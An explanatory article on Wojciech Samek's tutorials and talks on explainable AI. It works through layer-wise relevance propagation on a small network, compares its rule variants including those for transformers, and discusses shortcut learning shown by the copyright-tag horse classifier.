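# Wojciech Samek's tutorials and talks on explainable AI

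## The tutorials, workshops and talks, and their audiences

Wojciech Samek is a computer scientist in Berlin who has lectured since 2015 on explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people what a trained model's outputs are based on. His best-known events are two half-day tutorials he taught with Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). The first was in March 2017 at ICASSP, a major conference on acoustics, speech and signal processing, and the second was in June 2018 at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. His record also includes other tutorials and courses, research workshops, two edited books and more than a hundred invited talks, most of them about explanation.

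Samek came to explainable AI from research on brain signals. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek* page, he studied computer science in Berlin and Edinburgh, was a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames centre, and took his doctorate at TU Berlin in 2014 with a thesis on EEG, the electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp. He is now a professor at TU Berlin and jointly heads the AI department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied-research institute. Müller is the senior of the three. According to the biography on IEEE WCCI's *Speakers* page, he studied physics in Karlsruhe, took a doctorate in computer science in 1992, founded a data-analysis group in 1995 and became a professor at TU Berlin in 2006. Montavon, then a researcher in Müller's department, was first author of the paper the three wrote based on the ICASSP tutorial.

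### What there is to explain

Most of the models in the tutorials are neural network classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes ("cat", "rooster", "dog"). A network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A training procedure sets the weights by running labelled examples through the network and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

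In the introduction to their ICASSP talk, *Tutorial on Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Samek, Montavon and Müller (2017) described a network with 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. Anyone with a copy of such a network can inspect every parameter, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it classified a given photograph as "rooster". Researchers therefore call such a model a black box.

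In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (2017), the paper version of the tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller distinguish between "interpretation" and "explanation", which people use more or less interchangeably. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a class that the network predicts, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and texts are such domains because people can look at them or read them, but the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words are not. An explanation is the collection of input features that contributed to one particular decision. Each feature usually has a relevance score showing how much it contributed, and for an image the scores can be painted over the pixels as colours to make a heatmap.

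Take the class "motorbike". To interpret it is to ask what a motorbike typically looks like according to the network. The technique that the tutorial taught for this, activation maximization, searches for the image x that makes

log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

as large as possible. Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and the second term, weighted by λ, discourages extreme pixel values. The result is a prototype, often an unnatural-looking one, so the lecturers also showed versions that keep the search close to real data. On the slides of the methods part, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *ICASSP 2017 Tutorial on Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, conceded a deeper limit. Motorbikes come in many colours and people photograph them from many angles, so a good interpretation would have to grow as large as the variety of the class. They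 therefore moved on to the narrower question of why the network classifies this photograph as a motorbike. The patient in front of a doctor and the user of a brain-computer interface were their examples of people who need that second kind of answer.

The paper is also limited to post-hoc explanation, which starts from a trained model and leaves it unchanged. By "understanding", Montavon and colleagues meant a functional understanding of how outputs depend on inputs, not a "mechanistic or algorithmic" one. They expressly did not try to explain the network's internal representations.

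### Formats and audiences

The table lists the workshops on explainable AI that Samek helped organize and the conference tutorials and courses he taught on the subject. It leaves out summer schools and his tutorials on other subjects. Most of the dates come from Fraunhofer HHI and its joint project page with TU Berlin.

| Date | Conference and field | Format | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2016 | ICANN, neural networks | Workshop | Machine Learning and Interpretability |
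| Nov 2016 | ACCV, computer vision | Workshop | Interpretation and Visualization of Deep Neural Nets |
| March 2017 | ICASSP, signal processing | Tutorial | Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks |
| Sept 2017 | GCPR, pattern recognition | Tutorial | Interpretable Machine Learning |
| Dec 2017 | NIPS, machine learning | Workshop | Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what? |
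| June 2018 | CVPR, computer vision | Tutorial | Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision |
| Sept 2018 | MICCAI, medical imaging | Tutorial | Interpretable Machine Learning |
| Oct 2018 | ICIP, image processing | Tutorial | Interpretable Deep Learning |
| July 2019 | EMBC, biomedical engineering | Tutorial | Interpretable & Transparent Deep Learning |
| July 2020 | ICML, machine learning | Workshop | XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers |
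| Sept 2020 | ECML-PKDD, machine learning | Tutorial | Explainable AI for Deep Networks: Basics and Extensions |
| June 2021 | CVPR, computer vision | Tutorial talk in a workshop | XXAI: eXtending XAI towards Actionable Interpretability |
| July 2021 | ICML, machine learning | Tutorial in a workshop | Toward Explainable AI |
| June 2022 | HCI International, human-computer interaction | Tutorial | Explainable AI: Basics and Recent Developments |
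| June 2025 | HCI International, human-computer interaction | Course | Next-Generation Explainable AI |

The ICASSP and CVPR tutorials each took three and a half hours with a break. The signal-processing audience at ICASSP got an hour and a half on methods and an hour on applications and discussion. At CVPR, methods got 45 minutes and applications roughly twice that. In the CVPR timetable, Samek, Montavon and Müller (2018, *Tutorial on Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision*) put their initials beside each part. Müller gave the introduction, Montavon the techniques, Samek the applications, and Müller further applications and the wrap-up. The ICASSP timetable has no initials, but Samek's name comes first on the introduction slides and Montavon's on the methods slides, which suggests a similar division of labour. Samek and Müller taught the GCPR tutorial as a pair.

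The core was always layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the group's own method, which passes the output score backward through the network to the input. The examples changed with the audience. At ICASSP, the methods part used images and also quantum chemistry, where the question was how a molecule's geometry relates to a predicted property. The examples for vision researchers at CVPR were networks that guess age and gender from faces, detect photographs blended from two people, classify sports videos and answer questions about pictures. For MICCAI and EMBC, the group prepared medical applications. Fraunhofer HHI's March 2018 announcement of that year's tutorials describes the MICCAI audience as biomedical scientists, engineers and clinicians. The ICASSP slides contain a distinction that suits such an audience well. A drug regulator needs an explanation of the whole model to learn which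 drugs help most patients, while a patient needs an explanation of one prediction to learn which drug he should take.

The tutorials at first covered how to tell a good explanation from a bad one within the part on applications. The lecturers' main test was pixel flipping, which removes input features in order of relevance and records how fast the output falls. At ICIP in October 2018, evaluation became a separate part between methods and applications, and it stayed there at EMBC in 2019. At ECML-PKDD in 2020, a part called "Extensions" replaced it.

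Samek's later courses were aimed at a wider audience. His HCI International course, *Explainable AI* (Samek, 2022), was for theoretical and applied machine-learning researchers, and he expected 300 participants. *Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2025) was also for industry professionals and developers, and its last part covered large language models.

For audiences outside computer science, Samek often needed to change only a sentence. In the abstract of *Interpretable Deep Learning & its Applications in the Neurosciences*, a guest lecture at a Max Planck institute, Samek (2018) calls the lack of transparency a major drawback "when applying DNNs to the sciences". In the abstract of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Samek (2019) writes that this lack "may be a major drawback in practice". According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation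 Means More Interpretable Deep Learning*, a talk to data scientists at a 2018 industry conference began with machines that beat professionals at Go and poker. For the general public there were trade-fair stands, television features and an online demonstration in which visitors draw a digit and watch the heatmap form.

Müller, not Samek, gave a keynote at WCCI 2018, a congress on computational intelligence, on 9 July 2018. It was titled "Machine learning and AI for the sciences — towards understanding". The project page includes slides for the keynote, but Samek's list of talks omits it.

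Other researchers also gave tutorials in the field. CVPR 2018 hosted a separate one called "Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision", and Samek's 2021 CVPR talk was part of a workshop of the same name. His biography lists a 2025 Highly Cited Researcher award and several best-paper prizes, including the 2022 prize of *Digital Signal Processing*, the journal that published the ICASSP tutorial paper. The biography does not give the title of the winning article.

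### Five reasons for wanting an explanation

Why should engineers with an accurate classifier care how it works? Samek and Müller (2017), in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, the GCPR slides, gave five reasons:

1. to verify that the classifier works as expected;
2. to improve it;
3. to learn from it;
4. to use it in the sciences;
5. to comply with legislation.

The same five appear at ICASSP and, reworded, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Transparent*, a talk Samek gave to astroparticle physicists in 2018. He referred them to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, his 2017 paper with Thomas Wiegand and Müller, for more.

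Verification has the firmest basis. A test score measures how often a model is right on data like its training data, and a model can score well by exploiting an accident of that data. The slides included hypothetical examples of a car that crashes and a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis. The CVPR tutorial illustrated improvement with a sports-video classifier whose explanations concentrated on the borders of the clips, "as if it wants to watch more of it". When researchers played the videos in fast forward, without retraining the model, its accuracy rose.

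The third reason rested on a remark by the professional Go player Fan Hui about a move by the program AlphaGo: "I've never seen a human play this move." The remark is evidence that a machine can find something worth learning, but not that a heatmap would teach it to anyone, since no explanation method was involved. The scientific examples were more direct. When applied to a network that classifies EEG recordings, LRP picked out activity over the sensorimotor cortex, the brain region that governs movement. Neuroscientists would expect that, so the result is more a check on the method than a contribution to neuroscience.

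### The right to an explanation

For the fifth reason, Samek and Müller cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a "right to explanation", which the regulation may not contain. They added that interpretability can ensure that models comply with "proposed legislation", but the EU had already adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had popularized the phrase in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2017). Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi responded the same year with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions explaining an individual decision only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The binding articles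 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues read as a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it lets a person exercise their rights, which amounts to a right to explanation.

The EU Court of Justice took a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would be enough. If a company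 claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The lecturers' legal reason looks stronger now than it did in late 2017, but the ruling covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which excludes most image classifiers. One sufficient answer, according to the ruling, is to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A relevance score does not show this directly, because it measures how much each feature contributed to the outcome that occurred. "Ensure" was also too strong, because an explanation can reveal an unlawful decision without making it lawful.

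### The case for models that need no explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to explaining black box models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also criticized heatmaps for showing which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. Nor did she accept that accurate models have to be opaque. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple models are often as accurate as black boxes. Her main example was a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

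Samek and colleagues had answered this in their tutorials two years earlier. One ICASSP slide compared two approaches: training an interpretable model, or training the best model and then interpreting it. They wrote that the first approach yields a model that is "suboptimal or biased" because it assumes linearity or sparsity.

One of the lecturers' own examples supports both sides. On a standard collection of newsgroup posts, a neural network classified 80.19% of texts correctly, and a much simpler classifier working from word counts managed 80.10%, which is almost exactly Rudin's point. But the lecturers used the example to show that equal scores can hide different strategies. By their account, the network had picked out words that bear on the topic, while the simpler model had relied on word statistics. The dispute depends largely on the kind of data. No single pixel or EEG voltage means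 anything by itself, so explaining a trained model afterwards, as the tutorials do, is hard to avoid, although Rudin's group has built image classifiers that reason by comparison with prototypes. Rudin has the better argument for credit files and criminal records, which do consist of meaningful features and are also the cases in which a right to explanation matters most.

### From "Now what?" to control

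The organizers of the 2017 NIPS workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, subtitled "Now what?", wrote in its abstract that the theory of interpretability was still to be investigated and that the usefulness of the methods in practice "still needs to be demonstrated". Speakers from vision, language, neuroscience and medicine were to address practical usefulness, and Müller (2017) gave the *Opening Remarks*. The organizers planned a book of selected papers and invited contributions in a Springer series. It was published there in 2019 as *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a 439-page volume edited by Samek, Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Müller. Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is the opening chapter.

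By 2020 the tone was more confident. The abstract for ICML's *XXAI* workshop lists "robust heatmap-based explanations" of classifiers among the field's successes. It proposes extending the work to other kinds of model, such as random forests and systems that learn without labels or by trial and error, and to other forms of explanation, including dialogue with the user. It also proposes going "beyond explaining" by using explanations to improve and verify models, which was still to be done in 2017. *xxAI* (Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues, 2022), an open-access book with Müller and Samek among its editors, contains the revised and extended papers and also covers law, fairness and climate science.

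Samek's invited talks, which Fraunhofer HHI lists by title, followed the same course. In 2018 he gave talks titled "Opening the Black Box of Deep Learning" and "Making Deep Neural Networks Transparent". He presented "Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Classifiers" in 2020 and "Beyond Visualization: Using XAI for Better Models" in 2021. Between 2022 and 2024 he gave eight talks titled "Concept-Level Explainable AI", about methods that identify what a network has recognized as well as where it is in the image. Language models first appeared in the titles in 2024. In 2025 he spoke on "Inspecting AI Like Engineers: Mechanistic Understanding and Validation with SemanticLens", about a method for searching and comparing a model's neurons by meaning.

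The word "mechanistic" shows how far the programme had moved. In 2017 the three lecturers had set mechanistic understanding aside and treated the network as a function from inputs to outputs. Eight years later the subject was the components inside the network. In 2026, at a summer school in Kraków and a deep-learning meeting in Tromsø, Samek's title was "The Science of Understanding AI: From Explanation to Control". Titles show a speaker's aims but not whether he has achieved them.

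## How the tutorials teach layer-wise relevance propagation

The ICASSP tutorial paper explains simpler methods and their failures before it introduces layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with activation maximization, which searches for a prototype of a class. To keep the prototype realistic, Montavon and colleagues add a second model that rates how realistic an image is, or they search only among images that a generative model can produce. They warn against a second model that fits the data too closely, because the resulting realistic pictures could hide the classifier's faults.

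The rest of the paper is mostly about single predictions. A network small enough to calculate by hand is enough to follow it. This one has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(2x1 − 0.5x2)

f = h1 + 2h2

ReLU turns negative sums into zero. For the input (1, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and f is 5. An explanation has to divide the credit for the 5 between x1 and x2.

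### Slopes and values

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the squared gradient:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

In the example, f rises five times as fast as x1 because x1 acts with weight 1 through h1 and weight 2 × 2 through h2. A small increase in x2 raises f through h1 and lowers it by the same amount through h2. The scores are therefore 25 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The sensitivity scores sum to 25, but the output is 5. In general, the scores sum to ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the gradient, so they break down the steepness of f rather than its value. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues write, sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car. On handwritten digits, it produced scattered heatmaps that missed the strokes. Even in a linear model, a feature's score depends only on its weight, so every input gets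 the same explanation.

Simple Taylor decomposition does explain the value. It approximates f by a linear function around a root point x̃, an input for which f is zero, and reads the scores off the linear terms:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

In a ReLU network without biases (constants that neurons add to their sums), doubling the input doubles the output. Because of this, choosing a root point very close to the origin, on the line from the origin to x, makes the higher-order terms vanish. This leaves R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · x_i, or gradient times input. A feature now scores highly only if it is present and the network responds to it. In the example, the scores are (5, 0), which sum to the network's output of 5.

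One problem is that the root point is nearly a blank image, which has little to do with the photograph. On the digits, 38% of the total relevance came out negative, far more than the share of pixels that actually count against the digit. A nearer root point would be better, but there may not be one. Depth is a second problem, because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces whose number grows quickly with the number of layers. The gradient can therefore jump between two almost identical images, which researchers call the shattered gradient problem.

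### Passing relevance back, layer by layer

LRP, which Samek and his colleagues published in 2015, does not try to cross the whole network in one step. It runs the network forward and records the activation a_j of every neuron. Then it starts from the output score and works backward. A neuron k that holds relevance R_k divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to k's sum. The contribution of neuron j is a_j w_jk, its activation times the weight of the connection, and neuron j adds up what it gets from all the neurons above it:

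R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_j' a_j' w_j'k) R_k

The fractions for each neuron k sum to one, so the scores in every layer sum to f, apart from any share that goes to biases. Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation also lets one add up the scores within a region to calculate how much of a prediction came from the object and how much from the background.

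In the example, f passes back a relevance of 3 to h1 and 2 to h2. x1 contributed 1 to h1 and x2 contributed 2, so h1 passes back 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. x1 contributed 2 to h2 and x2 contributed −1, for a sum of 1. Dividing h2's relevance of 2 in the same proportions gives 4 to x1 and −2 to x2. The total relevance is therefore 5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

This result matches gradient times input, as it always does in ReLU networks, because dividing R_k by the neuron's own sum leaves exactly the factor that ordinary backpropagation would carry. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with shattered gradients, and any advantage LRP has over simple Taylor decomposition must come from its variants. The problem is already visible at neuron h2, which turned 2 units of relevance into 4 and −2. The shares would have been far larger if its two inputs had almost cancelled out.

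The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, which absorbs relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory. The gamma rule favours positive contributions by adding γ times the positive part of each weight to the weight itself. The alpha-beta rule distributes α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. Under that rule, h2 passes both of its units to x1, and the totals become 3 and 2.

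| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule between inputs and hidden neurons, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Positive-only rule | 3 | 2 | 5 |

(An ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use, but it makes the loss visible.)

The basic and positive-only rules both conserve relevance, so conservation can't show which is right about x2. The basic rule gives x2 no relevance, while the positive-only rule gives it two fifths of the total. Setting x2 to zero leaves f at 5, which supports the basic rule. But setting x1 to zero lowers f to 2, and that 2 comes entirely from x2, which supports the positive-only rule.

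The tutorial paper recommends starting with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and a special rule for pixels that accounts for the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have. If users need negative relevance or their heatmaps are too diffuse, it recommends switching to α = 2 and β = 1. On the digits, this setting made 5% of the relevance negative, whereas α = 3 made 30% negative, in a seemingly random pattern. If the heatmaps are still unsatisfactory, the paper suggests trying more rules and choosing among them with a test of heatmap quality.

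*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later work by Samek, Arras and colleagues, gives more specific advice about layers. For image classifiers, it reserves the basic rule for the very top of the network, where the function is simple. It recommends the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and for the topmost convolutional layers. The lower convolutional layers get the gamma or alpha-beta rule, because it is hard to tell there whether a single pixel helped or hurt. For text classifiers, the epsilon rule has worked well in all layers.

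### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far are just different ways of splitting a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition derives several of them by applying a Taylor expansion to each neuron separately instead of to the whole network. It assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k c_k. This is exactly true at the output and approximately true in lower layers, because c_k depends on the activations below only through nested sums that dilute the effect of any one of them. Under this assumption, R_k is a rescaled ReLU function of the activations in the layer below, so a linear expansion on its active side has no error.

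The last step is to choose a root point. In the example, the relevance of h2 is 2 · max(0, 2x1 − 0.5x2), which equals 2 at the input (1, 2). With the origin as root point, the expansion gives x1 a share of 4 and x2 a share of −2, as in the basic rule. Montavon and colleagues prefer a root point closer to the actual input, which they find by reducing only the inputs that excite the neuron until its activation reaches zero. Here, lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 gives the root point (0.5, 2). Because x2 has not changed, its share is 0 and x1's is 2, as in the positive-only rule.

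The derivation requires biases that are zero or negative, and the paper advises engineers to constrain them this way during training. The epsilon and gamma rules correspond to other root points. The alpha-beta rule has no such derivation except in its positive-only form, so the theory does not cover α = 2, β = 1, the setting the tutorial recommended for negative relevance.

### Rules that forget the later layers

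The treatment of x2 matters more in a deep network. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf examined eight methods that replace the gradient with custom backward rules, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. They found that, for every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, which distinguish classes such as "cat" and "dog". A heatmap that does not depend on those layers may show where the image has edges and contrast, but it cannot show why the network chose one class over the other.

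The small network helps show why this happens. Under the positive-only rule, h1 passes a third of its relevance to x1 and two thirds to x2, while h2 passes everything to x1. If ten layers in a row split relevance in these proportions, starting at the first neuron rather than the second changes the final shares by less than two percentage points, because repeatedly splitting relevance into positive fractions evens out differences. With the basic rule's fractions, the gap between the two starting points would instead grow by two thirds at every layer, which preserves the information from the later layers but also magnifies noise.

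*A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient times input if the root points stay constant for small changes in the input. If the root points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The neuron h2 is a small example, since (4, −2) and (2, 0) both come from valid expansions of the same function. The theory shows what each rule assumes, but it gives no strong reason to prefer one rule to another.

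LRP's developers respond to the critique in *When Explanations Lie* mainly by recommending a mix of rules. Three months before it appeared, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) already discussed how to choose a rule for each layer. With the basic or epsilon rule in the top layers, information about the chosen class at least survives those layers. But *When Explanations Lie* also covers such mixtures and finds that they help only partly, because lower layers that use positive-only rules still even out the differences between classes that reach them.

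Samek and colleagues concede that the positive-only rule tends to be too unselective on typical image classifiers. Yet they suggest it for every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no settings to tune. They also cite a network that answers questions about pictures, on which this rule did better than a mixture of rules. This default is the configuration most exposed to Sixt's objection. They also defend having a variety of rules because users can tune the choice against an objective measure of quality for their task. That is reasonable, but it makes the trustworthiness of the explanation depend on that of the measure.

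### Which rule is right for a transformer?

In *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, the slides of a 2025 keynote, Samek asked "Which redistribution rule is the right one" and gave separate answers for convolutional networks, LSTMs (an older kind of network for text and other sequences) and transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

LSTMs and transformers are difficult for layer-wise relevance propagation because they multiply activations by each other. The rules above divide relevance among the terms of a sum with fixed weights, and they do not cover a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. In an LSTM, one factor is a signal and the other is a gate that lets the signal through or blocks it. Researchers have tried giving all the relevance to the signal, dividing it in proportion to the two activations, and giving half to each. Giving it all to the signal worked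 best on standard LSTMs.

A transformer has a similar product in its attention layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), attention computes weights for the other tokens, multiplies their contents by these weights, and adds up the results. In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues treated the weights as constants, so that all the relevance went to the contents. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the contents. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, gives the same split for a product measured against a baseline of zero.

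Relevance that reaches the attention weights must then pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores x_i into positive weights s_i that sum to one. The AttnLRP rule is

R_i = x_i (R'_i − s_i Σ_j R'_j)

where R' is the relevance of the softmax outputs. This rule does not pass on all the relevance. Even if all N inputs are zero, the softmax still gives each output the value 1/N, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of the result as a hidden bias that belongs to no input. Earlier versions that forced full conservation here could become numerically unstable. For the layers that rescale activations to a standard size, AttnLRP keeps Ali's solution and passes the relevance through unchanged.

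Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with pixel flipping, once from the most relevant feature down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two curves. On Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for movie reviews, and Ali's version scored 1.72. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93 and 7.85. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7B, the token AttnLRP ranked most relevant was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for Ali's version. The difference was smaller with Flan-T5-XL, at 94% and 91%.

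On an image transformer the scores were 6.19 and 2.53, but most of that gain came from the gamma rule rather than the treatment of attention. Ali's version reached 6.06 when the researchers also gave it the gamma rule. They list having to adjust γ for image transformers as an open problem.

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes about as long as one backward pass, while methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for each token. It also scores the neurons inside the network. In the small language model Phi-1.5, the researchers traced the prediction that ice bears live in the "Arctic" to a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched that neuron off and amplified one for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, though it is a single example that the researchers chose.

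A second study from Samek's institute, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), makes the answer for transformers less clear. The researchers used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. An explanation of that choice should point to the verb's subject. The researchers compared both versions of LRP with plain gradient scores and with ALTI-Logit, which also divides up the output score but does not trace it back through the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

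| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, attention held constant | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

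AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama 3, but on GPT-2 it does worse than both ALTI-Logit and the older version of LRP it was meant to improve on. The gradient scores, which are sensitivity analysis or a close variant of it, are little better than chance on Llama 3 but equal AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model. The test assumes that a model which gets the verb right has used the subject, though the model could sometimes rely on another word. But that would not easily explain why the ranking reverses between GPT-2 and Llama 3, which have mostly similar components. Arras and colleagues write that they cannot yet explain the reversal.

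They also proved that both versions of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input on a modified network, which has the same output but treats certain quantities as constants when computing the gradient. Computing AttnLRP this way made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The proof also makes the disagreement easier to state, because the two versions differ largely in which parts of the network they hold constant.

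*Revisiting LRP*, another 2025 paper, argues that both choices leave out the separate positional encoding through which transformers get information about token order. It says that existing versions of LRP for transformers assign no relevance to this encoding and so violate the conservation principle on which the method rests.

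## How the talks show models that are right for the wrong reasons

On their GCPR slides, Samek and Müller asked whether two models with the same performance must use the same strategy. Their first example, the pair of newsgroup classifiers, shows that they don't have to, since the two had almost equal scores but relied on different words. It doesn't show that the simpler model was doing anything wrong, because the word statistics it used can be a good guide to a text's topic. Their second example, from image recognition, is stronger because one of the models relied on something unrelated to the task.

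### The copyright tag

The example comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), whose first author now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One is a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that describes many small patches of a picture, summarizes the descriptions in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. The other is a deep network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs. The table gives each model's average precision, which is high when the model ranks pictures of the class above all others, and the parts of the pictures that received the most relevance.

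| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Most relevant for Fisher vector | Most relevant for deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture, grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water | The boat |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag | Horse and rider |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

The two models scored almost the same on horse pictures, but the Fisher vector heatmaps were hottest in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, so using it raised the model's test score. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, but nobody seems to have noticed the tags.

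A heatmap alone would be weak evidence, so the researchers also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse".

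To explain why only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, Bach and colleagues pointed to the deep network's greater depth and its training on many classes at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave more specific reasons in the 2019 paper. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate features for different areas of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that one corner matters. The deep network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such flaws, and the same paper describes a deep network that had one.

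### Measuring the use of context

Boats were a less extreme case than horses. The Fisher vector classifier recognized them mostly by the water, and when the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". To compare whole classes, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that the makers of the benchmark had drawn around each object and calculated

μ = (average relevance of pixels outside the box) / (average relevance of pixels inside the box)

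A value of 1 means that, on average, a background pixel counts as much as an object pixel. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher values than the deep network. Its values were highest for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognized partly by water and sky. Indoor objects such as chairs and sofas also had high values. The GCPR slides include a similar comparison of two deep networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The more accurate network, GoogleNet, used less context, and both networks used more context for the classes on which they did worse.

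The measure counts everything inside the box around an object as part of that object, even though a box around a climbing aeroplane also contains a lot of sky. Relying on context is not always a mistake either, since people use rails to recognize a distant train. A high value is best read as a warning that the model may fail when the surroundings change.

### The horse that could not count

This kind of failure is named after Clever Hans, a horse that belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. In an example from Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI*, Hans was asked for the date of the following Friday if the eighth of the month was a Tuesday, and he tapped 11 times. According to TU Berlin's press release *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he got 90 per cent of his sums right by watching how the questioner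 reacted. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked this out in 1907 by changing the conditions, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they moved the tag. Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

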